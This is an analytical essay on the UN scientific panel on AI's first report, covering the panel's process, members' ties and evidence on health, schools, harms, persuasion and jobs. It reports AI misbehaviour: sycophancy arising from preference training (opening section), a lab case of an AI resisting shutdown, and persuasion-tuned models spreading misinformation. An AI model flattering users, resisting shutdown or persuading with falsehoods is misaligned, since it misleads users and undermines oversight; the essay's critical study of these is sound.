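### How a choice of target produces flattery

AI offers a clearer example than bridges, because developers choose an explicit target and then train a system to reach it. Suppose a company wants a helpful chatbot. It shows people pairs of answers to the same question and asks which they prefer. It then trains a second model, a reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts these choices. In the standard version, the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

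$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Finally, the company trains the chatbot to give answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and the chatbot can either agree or politely correct it. In this example, with invented numbers, the chatbot agrees 20% of the time before this training, and 60% of people who see both answers prefer the one that agrees. This mild preference makes the score for agreeing higher by only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. But if training fully succeeds, it multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.41/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds rise about 58-fold, so a 60% majority among raters leads the chatbot to agree in about 94% of cases.

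Something similar happens in practice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues found that both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that flattered the user's views over a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. According to Global Issues' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the UN panel's July report links such behaviour to several severe mental health incidents, including deaths.

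Nobody in the example misused anything. The users asked honest questions, the raters gave honest opinions and the company wanted to be helpful. But the company made a moral choice when it defined "helpful" as "what people prefer when they read it". It could have asked fact-checkers to do the rating, or asked users a week later whether the advice had turned out well. Either choice would have produced a different chatbot, with faults of its own. Fact-checkers might reward correct answers that nobody can follow, and a delayed survey would miss people who had stopped using the product.

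The example supports the claim that designs favour some outcomes, but not the idea that the chatbot is itself bad. It also shows a weakness in Formica's statement that technology reflects the priorities of those who make it, since the flattering chatbot reflects what its makers measured rather than what they wanted. His next sentence, about what a system "measures, ignores, and optimises", describes the problem better. It also suggests that an assessor would need to ask a developer for the training target and the evidence that it matches the stated aim. Companies hold most of that information, and a panel that reviews published research sees only what they choose to release.

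## What governments asked of the panel, and how it worked

The Holy See asked for a rigorous assessment but did not define rigour. The 34 speakers before it on 19 June were more specific. Some hoped the panel would tell them what to do, while others warned it not to. Several asked how 40 people with jobs in universities, companies and state institutions could stay independent of the industry they were assessing. The co-chairs answered some questions more fully than others, as the transcript from UN Transcripts shows.

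### Whether the panel should make recommendations

Uruguay spoke first, for the Group of 77 and China. It asked what the panel would recommend on equitable access to AI, how countries might finance that access, and how to deal with barriers such as intellectual property. It also asked whether the July report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations".

Bengio answered that the panel makes none. He said that if it did, it would quickly become politicised, and its members would find it harder to keep to the evidence.

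Four delegations that spoke after this answer still referred to the panel's recommendations. China wanted them to be "practical, effective, and actionable". The Philippines asked for specific ones for developing countries, Kenya looked forward to them, and Bangladesh asked how they would stop large technology companies from exploiting poorer countries' dependence. These delegates were probably reading from prepared texts, but the Group of 77 was also divided. India aligned itself with the group's statement and then told the panel to avoid "policy prescription". Switzerland, which isn't a member of the group, agreed with India.

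Ressa was less strict than Bengio. She told delegates that making policy was their job, but moments later she said, "So we recommend, but you must create and implement policies". She may have misspoken, or the transcription software may have made an error. In her opening remarks, though, she had said that the window to act was open and that the panel was asking governments to act. She didn't say which action to take, so this is arguably within the mandate, but a government content with its present rules would still take it as a recommendation.

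The report itself also comes close to recommending policy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls structured dialogue between developers, governments and scientists "critical" and describes a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for hosting it. Both are judgements about what ought to happen, and the second favours the UN, which houses the panel.

At a press conference on 1 July, reporters pressed the co-chairs on the same point. An Al Jazeera correspondent asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to analyse models before their release, according to the UN Transcripts record. Bengio repeated that making recommendations was not the panel's role. Ressa, however, said the most urgent change in governance was to regulate the systems that persuade and manipulate people, instead of policing individual pieces of content. She presented this as a finding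 of the report, but it is hard to distinguish from advice.

### Balance, scope and tone

India wanted the panel to give "equal attention" to the ways developing countries could benefit from AI, and to keep strictly to its mandate. Morocco also asked it to explain what AI does for development, not only what risks follow. Bengio agreed with India about the mandate. On the balance between risks and opportunities, Ressa said only that the panel's debates had covered both, and that members from the global South had a strong voice in looking for opportunities.

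The panel used a different standard from India's. Its report defines "balanced" as evaluating data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". Under that definition, a balanced assessment could spend most of its pages on risks if most of the evidence concerned them. The resolution lists opportunities, risks and impacts without weighting them, so the mandate can be read as calling for equal attention but does not require it.

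Russia wanted the report to cover only non-military uses of AI. Bengio confirmed that the panel had left out military applications. He added that the report would cover how AI systems that find flaws in software can also help criminals and terrorists. The boundary therefore depends on who uses the tool, so the panel may discuss extortionists who use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, but not an army that does so with the same model.

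South Korea said that governance should be "evidence-driven rather than fear-driven", and should neither stifle innovation nor wait for harm. France told the panel not to be afraid to sound the alarm. A warning backed by strong evidence can satisfy both countries, but the two positions conflict when the evidence is early, as when an AI system resists being shut down in a laboratory test but nobody has seen it do so in ordinary use. Neither country got a direct answer. Bengio had said earlier that governments should consider how much is at stake, since some risks are more manageable than others.

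The transcript of the 19 June exchange shows no remarks by the United States or Paraguay, which had both voted against the appointments in February. It does not show whether US diplomats were in the room. Nobody repeated the objection US delegate Lauren Lovelace had made in the February debate, that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as quoted in the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. The exchange was mostly among governments that supported the panel but disagreed about its job.

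### What delegations asked about independence and method

The European Union asked the most detailed questions about safeguards. It asked how the panel managed conflicts of interest in practice, given that many members have ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. It also wanted safeguards to keep those organisations out of the panel's internal deliberations, and asked how the report would show scientific disagreement.

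Ressa pointed to the members' continuing disclosures of interest, confidentiality arrangements, and strict limits on who can enter the panel's meetings or see its documents. She said it was natural and healthy for governments and companies to watch the panel, as long as they did not try to steer it. When members worry about undue influence, she said, they raise it with one another. This openness is internal to the panel and gives outsiders no way to check.

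The United Kingdom asked whether the panel would publish its methodology, and how members and non-members had shared the drafting. According to the United Nations, it had urged the new members in February to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle differences, and to publish those procedures. The co-chairs described their working methods on 19 June but did not say whether they would publish a methodology.

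The UK also asked how the panel would avoid duplicating the International AI Safety Report, a separate review, chaired by Bengio, of research on general-purpose AI. Ressa returned to the question after the presiding officer had begun to close the meeting, saying that the panel had relied on that report's synthesis and would cite it.

Other delegations asked narrower questions.

| Delegation | Question | Answer on 19 June |
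|---|---|---|
| Poland and Latvia | Which risks are most acute or least appreciated? | Bengio said people underestimate how many different courses AI progress could take |
| Latvia | Will AI serve people who speak less widely used languages? | Ressa said the panel had paid significant attention to languages |
| Indonesia | How does the panel treat differences between generations? | Ressa said it was not a separate topic, but AI literacy teaching should suit people's age |
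| Luxembourg | What does the report contain on children's rights and safety? | Ressa said several sections cover this, including sexual exploitation and abuse |
| Ethiopia | Which gaps in method did the panel find, and how did it handle them? | No direct answer |
| United Arab Emirates | Does the report cover people with disabilities? | No answer |

Baerbock, the Assembly's president, had invited delegations to send questions in writing, so some may have received fuller answers later.

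### From seven working groups to one text

The UN General Assembly had told the panel what to produce, but not how. Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, notes in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations that this is unusual. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, a plenary of member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and decisions. The AI panel's members had to make their own rules while writing their first report.

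They began by choosing seven themes and forming a working group for each:

- the science of AI, its advances and where it may go next
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- effects on the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability.

Members ranked the groups and picked those where they thought they could contribute most. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule, circulated drafts and reported problems, but had no extra say over the content. The panel gave every member access to every group's drafts and meetings so that the groups would not work in isolation. The whole panel also met online once a week.

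In April the members met for three days in Madrid, where they agreed on the report's structure and scope. An editorial group grew out of those discussions, with at least one volunteer from each working group. It met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions and catch tasks that nobody had taken on, and any member could attend. Most members had two or three meetings a week, and by the end the panel had held more than 60 virtual meetings. The seven working groups' work became the seven parts of the report's chapter on findings by domain.

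According to Ressa, any member could challenge the wording during drafting, add evidence or register that they could not support a sentence. At the end, each member had time to read the whole text and decide whether to sign off on it. The panel had created this step in Madrid because it worried that one determined opponent might block the entire report. A member who refused to sign could have that disagreement stated at the end of the report but could not stop publication, and no member refused.

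The members also had help. The preliminary report names three people from United Nations University who gave "editing and drafting support", and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies including the ITU, UNESCO and the UN human rights office. A footnote explains that the drafting staff answer to the panel on content and to the university on administration. These details partly answer the UK's question about non-members, but they don't show which passages the non-members drafted.

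### "The floor of our concern, not the ceiling"

Ressa told delegates that when 40 scientists must agree, they "build toward the center", and the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. She said governments should therefore regard the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". On 1 July she repeated the phrase and called the report "the minimum we all agree on".

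The panel's disclaimer does not quite support Ressa's account. It describes a "broad consensus" and adds that "no member is expected to endorse every single point". Members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", where the panel presumably meant "unanimous". Bengio's account also differs from Ressa's, as he said that finding consensus sometimes meant including what "a sufficient majority" accepted. If a majority was enough to include a sentence, some sentences may be more alarming than some members would like, and the report isn't strictly a minimum.

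Seeking consensus can also remove claims about benefits. If members could not agree that AI will raise economic growth, the report would leave out a confident forecast of growth, just as it would leave out a confident forecast of disaster. A report written this way is cautious about both, so it could understate members' hopes as well as their concerns.

It is also unclear why no member used the right to dissent. The members may really have agreed. But before the sign-off, they had already negotiated over the sentences most likely to provoke dissent, and had presumably softened or cut some of them. A member with one remaining objection would have had to disagree publicly with 39 colleagues over a report they had all spent months on. The panel has not published what it removed, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

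In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and colleagues object to this treatment of disagreement. They note that the panel describes its task as documenting both consensus and disagreement among scientists, yet presents a smoothed consensus. They would prefer the panel to print competing views with the basis for each. They have a point, since the report does not show where the 40 members disagreed or how many took each side. But it is more open about uncertainty than they imply. It lists seven areas where the panel cannot draw confident conclusions, and explains that forecasts of AI's effect on productivity diverge because economists make different assumptions.

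### What the members could check in the time they had

The panel had about four and a half months between appointment and publication, but Ressa said the writing took "about a month and a half" and that the figures ran through May. The reference list includes a news story dated 1 June, and on 19 June Bengio spoke of the sign-off as finished, so the members probably had less than three weeks to read the final text.

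The reference list shows small signs of haste. Among its 386 entries, one *Science* paper on flattering chatbots appears twice in a row, and the International AI Safety Report also has two entries. These duplicates do not make any finding wrong, but they suggest that people were still merging the groups' drafts late in the process and had little time to check the result.

The process offers some protection. Because every member could read every draft, a specialist in child safety could catch a mistake by a specialist in computing, and vice versa. No single government or company could insert a sentence without getting it past members from many other countries and employers. Nobody had a veto, so nobody could block the report to force changes.

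It offers much less protection against errors or omissions that the members share. The panel's account of its process mentions no review by outside experts, and Bengio said the panel might later set up a way to consult them. The report cites work by several members, including Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf, Anna Korhonen, Tuka Alhanai and Sonia Livingstone. That is normal when a body recruits leading researchers, but it is also a reason for others to check how the members weigh their own studies. Without a published method for finding and selecting research, readers can't tell whether the panel overlooked a relevant study or rejected it.

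The panel also faces the opposite complaint, that a yearly report is too slow. The EU said AI was developing too fast for annual reporting cycles and asked for interim advice. It suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, from cybersecurity to the labour market. The panel plans briefs on the environment and child safety, both on the EU's list, and on how well governance instruments work. It may add others on space, quantum technology, courts and financial markets. Briefs could keep governments more up to date, but Oweke writes that they get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

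### The members' employers

Tucker and colleagues, five researchers linked to the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden, published their criticism a week after the report came out. They object that the panel asks for trust without giving the public a way to check whether that trust is deserved. They say they have found no evidence of capture and do not doubt the members' integrity. One of the five, Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel.

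The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists the four members from large US technology companies that Oweke mentions. Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya, Joëlle Barral works at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Other members also have commercial ties. Andrei Neznamov, the Russian member, is a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. Román Orús co-founded the company Multiverse Computing, and Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud before moving to a research laboratory.

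The report's box on open-source AI shows why this matters. It praises the benefits of open-source AI and traces its history through models including Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Sberbank's GigaChat. Each of these companies has a current or former senior employee on the panel. The box may be entirely fair, since any history of open models would include Llama and Qwen, and the text also warns that nobody can recall a model after its release. But readers can't find out whether those four members wrote the passage, commented on it or stayed out of the discussion.

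Other bodies are more open about their experts' interests. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish full declarations and to set up a committee with rules on when members must step aside.

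The panel's main reply is that members serve in a personal capacity. As UN "experts on mission", they have also promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. That promise should deter a company from dictating the report's wording, but it can't do much about a researcher who has spent ten years at the company and sincerely shares its view of which risks are serious.

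The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative recommended a stricter rule in its *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. No one on the core committee would have had direct ties to industry or government, but each working group could have included up to three people with industry ties. This seems a sensible compromise, because companies know things about their models that they don't publish, and a panel with no access to people who work on those models would understand the technology less well.

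The panel is also less geographically balanced than its members' nationalities suggest. The members from Senegal, Egypt, Iran, Nigeria and Saint Kitts and Nevis all hold posts at universities in North America or Switzerland. They may know their home countries well, and Ressa described many members as "hybrid" for this reason. But Uganda's question about how the panel would draw on African data and expertise was about research done in Africa, and having African members does not guarantee that the panel will use it.

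### Donors, staff and priorities

The panel names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and does not separate money from help in kind. Tucker and colleagues find it awkward that a body concerned about concentrated power depends on three rich governments and the Omidyar Network, a private fund created with technology wealth. Tech Policy Press, which published their article, discloses that it has also received grants from the network. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) makes a similar observation but is less critical. It argues that rich countries have a greater responsibility to pay because they have most of the computing power and money, provided that they also share control.

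Governments created much of this problem when they adopted resolution 79/325, which required the UN to support the panel "within existing resources" and invited voluntary contributions for the rest. On 19 June Bengio was still asking delegations to help pay for future meetings like the one in Madrid. Tucker and colleagues propose a pooled fund, so that no donor's money supports a particular piece of work. That would weaken any single donor's influence, although the panel would still depend on donors as a group.

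The panel's staffing is a separate concern. Oweke writes that UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and that governments were unwilling to make the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies the secretariat and wanted to draw on the wider UN system. The preliminary report nevertheless names that office's head, Amandeep Singh Gill, as coordinator of the secretariat, with staff from other agencies supporting it. Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the office, which has its own policy aims, and the scientific work. The panel's rules partly provide one by making drafting staff answer to the panel on content.

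Their doubts about the panel's independence from governments are weaker. They say it is unclear whether states filter the panel's output or whether the panel sets its own agenda. But the report's disclaimer gives the panel full discretion over the content, and Bengio had explained in June that the members chose the themes. The panel's offer to "take on new tasks as set by Member States" is a better reason for concern, because governments may come to choose more of the questions it studies.

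Tucker and colleagues also think the report puts too much emphasis on frontier models and catastrophe, and too little on the inequality and other harms that existing systems cause. They suspect this reflects the interests of the panel's best-known members. The contents page doesn't really support the criticism of the report's emphasis. Of the eight headings in the main chapter on evidence, two concern rapidly improving capabilities and AI agents, while others deal with unequal access, languages, misinformation and human rights. The co-chairs' presentation on 1 July fits the criticism better, since Ressa's three headlines were about pace, power and control. The panel has not explained how it ranked its topics, beyond Bengio's remark that it chose the most pressing ones for policy.

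Tucker and colleagues' last major objection is that the panel relies heavily on evidence from developers or organisations close to them. The panel itself warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. One example Tucker and colleagues give is the estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every few months. The estimate comes from METR, a non-profit group that tests models and does not sell them, so it is a poor example of self-assessment. Their broader point is still sound. A panel with no laboratory has to use whatever evidence exists, but it could at least mark which results come from the company that built the model.

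In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Salvaggio criticizes the report's language but singles out as sensible its point that decisions about design and deployment are the primary drivers of harm. The Holy See had made a similar point to the Assembly when it said that systems embody choices.

### The IPCC and the International AI Safety Report

Many of these arguments come back to how the panel differs from two other bodies that assess research for governments.

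| | UN panel on AI | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to manage the risks | Climate change, its effects and possible responses |
| Writers | 40 members whom the General Assembly appointed | More than 100 contributing experts, with Bengio as chair | Hundreds of volunteer scientists |
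| Governments' role in the text | None | Experts they nominate comment on drafts | They review drafts and approve the summary line by line |
| Time between full reports | One year | About one year | Six to seven years |

At the IPCC, government delegates go through the summary for policymakers sentence by sentence. The scientists who wrote the full report attend and can reject any change that contradicts it. By then, outside experts and governments have commented on the drafts. For the first volume of the sixth assessment, published in 2021, the authors had to address more than 78,000 comments. The AI panel could not have handled nearly that many in six weeks.

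Government approval can also weaken a summary. In 2014, governments took out figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report. Bengio had this kind of "political wrangling" in mind on 1 July, when an AFP reporter asked whether the panel was repeating the IPCC's early mistake of describing a problem without proposing solutions. He replied that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth, and that people who had seen the IPCC's difficulties had advised the panel to keep the two apart. He added that scientists, including himself and Ressa, could still argue for policies outside the panel. This is fair, but the public has to remember which role a famous co-chair is speaking in.

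Under the slow procedure, governments can't easily dismiss a summary afterwards because they have approved every line. No government is committed to the AI panel's report in this way. South Korea had asked to see the report before the Geneva meeting, and governments received it five days ahead, on the day of publication. *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, suggested a middle course in which an advisory council could review the annual report and add footnotes. This would have let governments record their objections without changing the scientists' words.

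The International AI Safety Report is closer to the panel in speed and in not needing government approval. Its subject is narrower, because it concentrates on risks and does not survey AI's benefits for farming or schools. The UK worried that the two would duplicate each other. The panel relied on the older report for much of its account of capabilities and risks, which saved time and may have been the only way it could finish by July. But this makes it harder to treat the two as independent sources. When they agree that nobody can yet reliably control highly autonomous AI, the panel is partly repeating the older report's synthesis, and the two groups have the same chair.

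## What the report found about benefits, harms and control of AI

The panel ran no studies of its own, so its findings about health, schools, jobs and power are only as reliable as the research it chose and its summaries of that research. Its sources range from randomised trials to a trade magazine's story about a company's product. Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the panel's secretariat, made a stronger claim in the UN's press release on the day of publication, saying that AI's unequal benefits were now on the record and "independently verified".

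The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* argues throughout that AI brings benefits when it has a well-defined task and the institutions around it already work, and that access to a tool alone brings little benefit. It also argues that the harms fall mostly on particular groups, such as children, women and speakers of less common languages.

### Eye screening, triage and food aid

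Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy, which can lead to blindness unless doctors treat it in time. AI can look for the damage in a photograph of the retina and flag patients who need a specialist. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, AI has helped to screen over 600,000 people in India and saved thousands from preventable blindness, together with an existing care network that made sure patients got treatment.

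The number of people screened can be counted, but the number whose sight was saved has to be inferred, and it depends on how many cases ordinary doctors would have caught anyway and how many patients went for treatment after the AI system flagged them. The main study the panel cites, by Brant and colleagues (2025), is about how accurately the algorithm performs in India. The other, by Beede and colleagues (2020), is about clinics in Thailand, where the system rejected many photographs because nurses had taken them in poor light. The Thai study supports the panel's view that local conditions decide whether a tool works, but it is not evidence of how many people in India kept their sight.

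The panel had stronger evidence for another kind of screening, mammography, but cites it only in half a sentence about "early disease screening". A randomised trial in *The Lancet* (2026) compared AI-supported mammography with the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan.

The weakest health figure concerns triage, the sorting of patients at first contact. The panel writes that an AI assistant in a "national digital health application" reached 93% diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for a "comparable foreign solution". It names neither product, but it cites a trade magazine's story about an assistant from the health business of Sberbank, the Russian bank where panel member Andrei Neznamov works. The panel doesn't say which patients the test included or who decided the correct diagnosis, and the figure means little without that information. The panel also reports better outcomes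 from AI support for health workers in Kenya, citing a May 2026 preprint whose lead author, Bilal Mateen, is another panel member.

The panel describes systems that forecast food shortages by combining weather data, satellite images and crop conditions. When a forecast is bad enough, aid agencies send cash or food before the harvest fails. The panel writes that households that got this early help, in deployments across 12 countries, tended to have more varied and more regular meals, and that fewer of them skipped meals or sold belongings to get by.

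This is good evidence for sending help early, but weak evidence for AI. To measure what AI adds, researchers would have to compare AI forecasts with ordinary ones, such as those based on rainfall records, while giving households the same help at the same point. The panel describes no such comparison and gives no reference for the 12 countries. The missing source is probably a World Food Programme review of early action from 2015 to 2024, which appears in the panel's reference list but is never cited in the text. If so, the evidence comes from an agency that runs such programmes, and some of it may predate the AI systems the panel describes.

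### The maths trial in Türkiye

The panel's most detailed example is a trial of AI tutors at a large high school in Türkiye, described in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024). The panel dates the experiment to 2025, the year a journal published it, but the researchers ran it in autumn 2023 with GPT-4, a much weaker model than those available now.

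Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty classes, from the ninth to the eleventh grade, took part. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups. They had only 52 laptops, so their assignment method took account of timetable clashes. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and never the full solution. The school had already placed pupils in ordinary classes at random, which makes the groups comparable. The main analysis left out honours classes, which the school had not filled at random.

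Each group had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths. A session had three parts:

- the teacher reviewed a topic and solved examples on the board
- pupils worked on practice problems with the help their group was allowed
- pupils sat an exam without books, notes or laptops, on problems very similar to those they had practised.

The practice and the exam both counted towards pupils' grades, and independent graders marked them. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores used to calculate the percentages. In this table, the score for each of the two AI groups is the control group's average plus the estimated effect of the tool.

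| Group | Practice score out of 100 | Exam score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no clear difference) |

The percentages look large partly because the scores were low. The 17% loss was 5.4 points out of 100. With the usual margin of error, the results are consistent with a true loss of between about 3% and 30%.

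Bastani and colleagues then looked for the cause. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when they asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times. If its logical errors had misled pupils, they should have done especially badly on exam questions that matched the problems it got wrong, but the researchers found no evidence of this. They found a simpler possible explanation in the chat logs, where most pupils using GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it. These pupils mistakenly thought they had learned as much as the control group, while pupils with GPT Tutor overestimated how well they had done in the exam.

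The panel reports the percentages correctly but overstates what they show. It says the results suggest "weaker long-term skill acquisition" and discusses the trial under a heading about "durable learning". Pupils sat each exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial did not measure what they remembered a month later. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, Dolan (2026) lists this as a limit of the study, along with its use of only one school and one subject. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that long-term learning needed "much more work".

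The panel also credits GPT Tutor's results to hints and step-by-step reasoning, but leaves out that teachers had given the tutor the correct solution to every problem, along with common mistakes and how to respond to them. An education ministry that copied only the hints would have a tutor that still got many problems wrong. Even with the teachers' preparation, GPT Tutor only avoided the harm and did not raise exam scores.

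### Other trials in schools

Longer trials give a somewhat better picture of guided tutors. *One Click Away* (2026) covers a two-year experiment in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Randomly chosen pupils used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor set to coach them instead of giving answers. Their maths improved by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and the exam loss in Türkiye was about 0.2.) The gain is small, but it lasted well beyond a single lesson. Because the pupils received the site's exercises together with the tutor, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from AI.

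*The Double-Edged Sword of AI* (Polanco-Jiménez and De Witte, 2025) also compares tailored and generic chatbots, in a trial with 2,440 secondary students. A chatbot tailored to the curriculum raised the share of students who completed a module by 9.7 percentage points, while a generic one lowered it by 5. The Hechinger Report describes a trial in Taiwan in which every student had the same AI tutor for learning Python, a programming language. Those who got problems in a personalised order did better than those who got them in a fixed order. All the students had volunteered, so they may have been keener than most.

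A trial of AI for teachers had less encouraging results. Sungu and other researchers gave an AI assistant to some of 193 teachers in a Turkish private school chain, who mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. According to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*, these teachers' pupils found lessons less interesting and less enjoyable. Average achievement did not change, but achievement fell among pupils whose teachers had weaker results beforehand. The control group could use other AI tools, so the trial compared this assistant with whatever teachers chose for themselves.

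The panel says that benefits depend on how teachers use AI, and that schools have seen gains with well-designed AI tools and well-prepared teachers. For those gains, it cites a 2017 paper about One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave children cheap laptops years before ChatGPT existed. The claim may well be true, but that paper can't support it. The panel also cites a more relevant study, a 2025 randomised trial in which an AI tutor outperformed active learning in class, but never describes the result. Brookings' *What the research shows about generative AI in tutoring* fairly summarises the field as one where many claims go beyond the good evidence, though several recent trials are promising.

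### Harm to children and vulnerable users

An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, according to the panel. A deepfake is a fake image, video or recording that AI makes of a real person. UNICEF, the UN children's agency, published the estimate in 2026, based on surveys of children. Surveys can find abuse that never reaches the police, but children can't report images they haven't seen, and some may be unsure how an image was made, so the estimate is best read as a rough indication of scale.

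The panel also cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity whose analysts assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child abuse in 2025. This count is more certain than the earlier figure because trained people examined the material. It is also much less complete, because the charity can only assess what people report or its analysts find, so the two figures do not conflict.

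Women are the other main targets. The panel writes in one chapter that women are the vast majority of targets in deepfake pornography, but in another it writes that they are the targets in "99% of deepfake videos", without mentioning pornography. The narrower claim is probably right, since the panel's section on elections describes 82 deepfakes of public figures.

Flattery by chatbots is well documented. The panel cites a 2026 paper in *Science* which found that flattering AI made people less willing to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the chatbot. It is much harder to establish whether flattery has caused deaths. The panel's main case is a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after long, intimate exchanges with a chatbot that did not direct him to help. The account comes from his mother's testimony to the US Congress. The panel calls such deaths "documented" in its summary,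 but in the body of the report it presents the chatbots' role in them as an allegation in court cases.

An experiment on this question would be unethical, so lawsuits and medical case reports may be the best evidence available for some time. They can show that a chatbot responded terribly to someone in danger, but not how often this happens or how many people a chatbot has talked out of harming themselves. The panel reports harmful responses in 9% of interactions but gives no separate reference for that figure, so readers can't tell which chatbots the studies tested or what counted as harmful.

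The panel also reports benefits, saying that chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term about as well as human company. It adds that US regulators have approved several AI assistants for mental health, and that over half of American psychologists use them. The report appears to have swapped the references for these last two claims, citing a psychiatric association's web page for the one about regulators and a regulator's document for the one about psychologists.

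### Privacy and discrimination

AI makes it cheaper to watch whole populations and gives companies a reason to collect and keep more personal data, which they need to build AI systems. The panel treats both as threats to privacy, but it offers few measurements of how much surveillance has grown.

The report has firmer evidence on discrimination, although its most concrete example appears only in a note to the reference list. The American Civil Liberties Union counted at least 14 wrongful arrests in the United States after police relied on facial recognition, and nearly all of those arrested were Black. The count can't give an error rate and may miss cases that never became public, but it is better evidence of a violated right than a general statement that biased systems can cause unfair outcomes. The panel adds that people affected by an AI system's decision also struggle to challenge it,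 because many systems don't show how they reach their decisions.

### Persuasion and elections

The panel's evidence on persuasion comes mostly from experiments. In the largest, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people discuss political issues with AI models and measured how far their opinions moved. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These gains are relative, so if an ordinary model moved opinion by 8 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% gain would bring that to about 12.

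The panel reports that between 15% and 40% of the optimised models' claims were probably misinformation, and that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones, but no better. Because people did not penalise a model for being wrong, a developer who trains a model only to persuade has little reason to keep it accurate. The panel also reports that more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. This is probably because models persuade by making many factual-sounding claims, and get more of them wrong as they add more.

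One persuasion-optimised model shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. But the people in these experiments had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics. In a real campaign, voters can ignore the chatbot, and they also hear from friends, newspapers and the other side. The panel notes that the result comes from a laboratory setting, but elsewhere it presents elections "heavily influenced" by deepfakes as documented fact. It is more careful in its detailed section on elections, where it notes that experts disagree about the cases. Its most serious case, the annulment of Romania's presidential election in 2024, was based largely on how a platform had promoted content.

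The panel also leaves out good news from its own references. To support a sentence about AI that exploits "cognitive and emotional vulnerabilities", it cites two studies by Costello, Boissin and colleagues. According to their titles, conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The panel should have explained, in a report presented as balanced, that the same persuasive ability can correct a false belief or spread one.

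### Young workers in the United States and Denmark

Employment among US workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel takes the contrast as evidence that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions.

That is possible, but the studies also measured different things. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records to compare young workers in exposed occupations with other workers. The fall in employment it found is relative to the comparison group, so it can be much larger than the percentage of jobs lost. For example, if employment falls by 7% among young people in exposed jobs and grows by 9% in the comparison group, the relative fall is about 15%. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed Danish workers of all ages in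 11 occupations in 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours.

Both results can therefore be true, even within a single country. Suppose that 8 of every 100 workers in exposed occupations are aged 22 to 25. A 15% fall in their number would remove 1.2 jobs per 100, which could easily go unnoticed in an average for all ages. An employer who stops hiring junior workers may also leave everyone else's wages and hours unchanged. The US records also cover a later period, when more firms were using AI.

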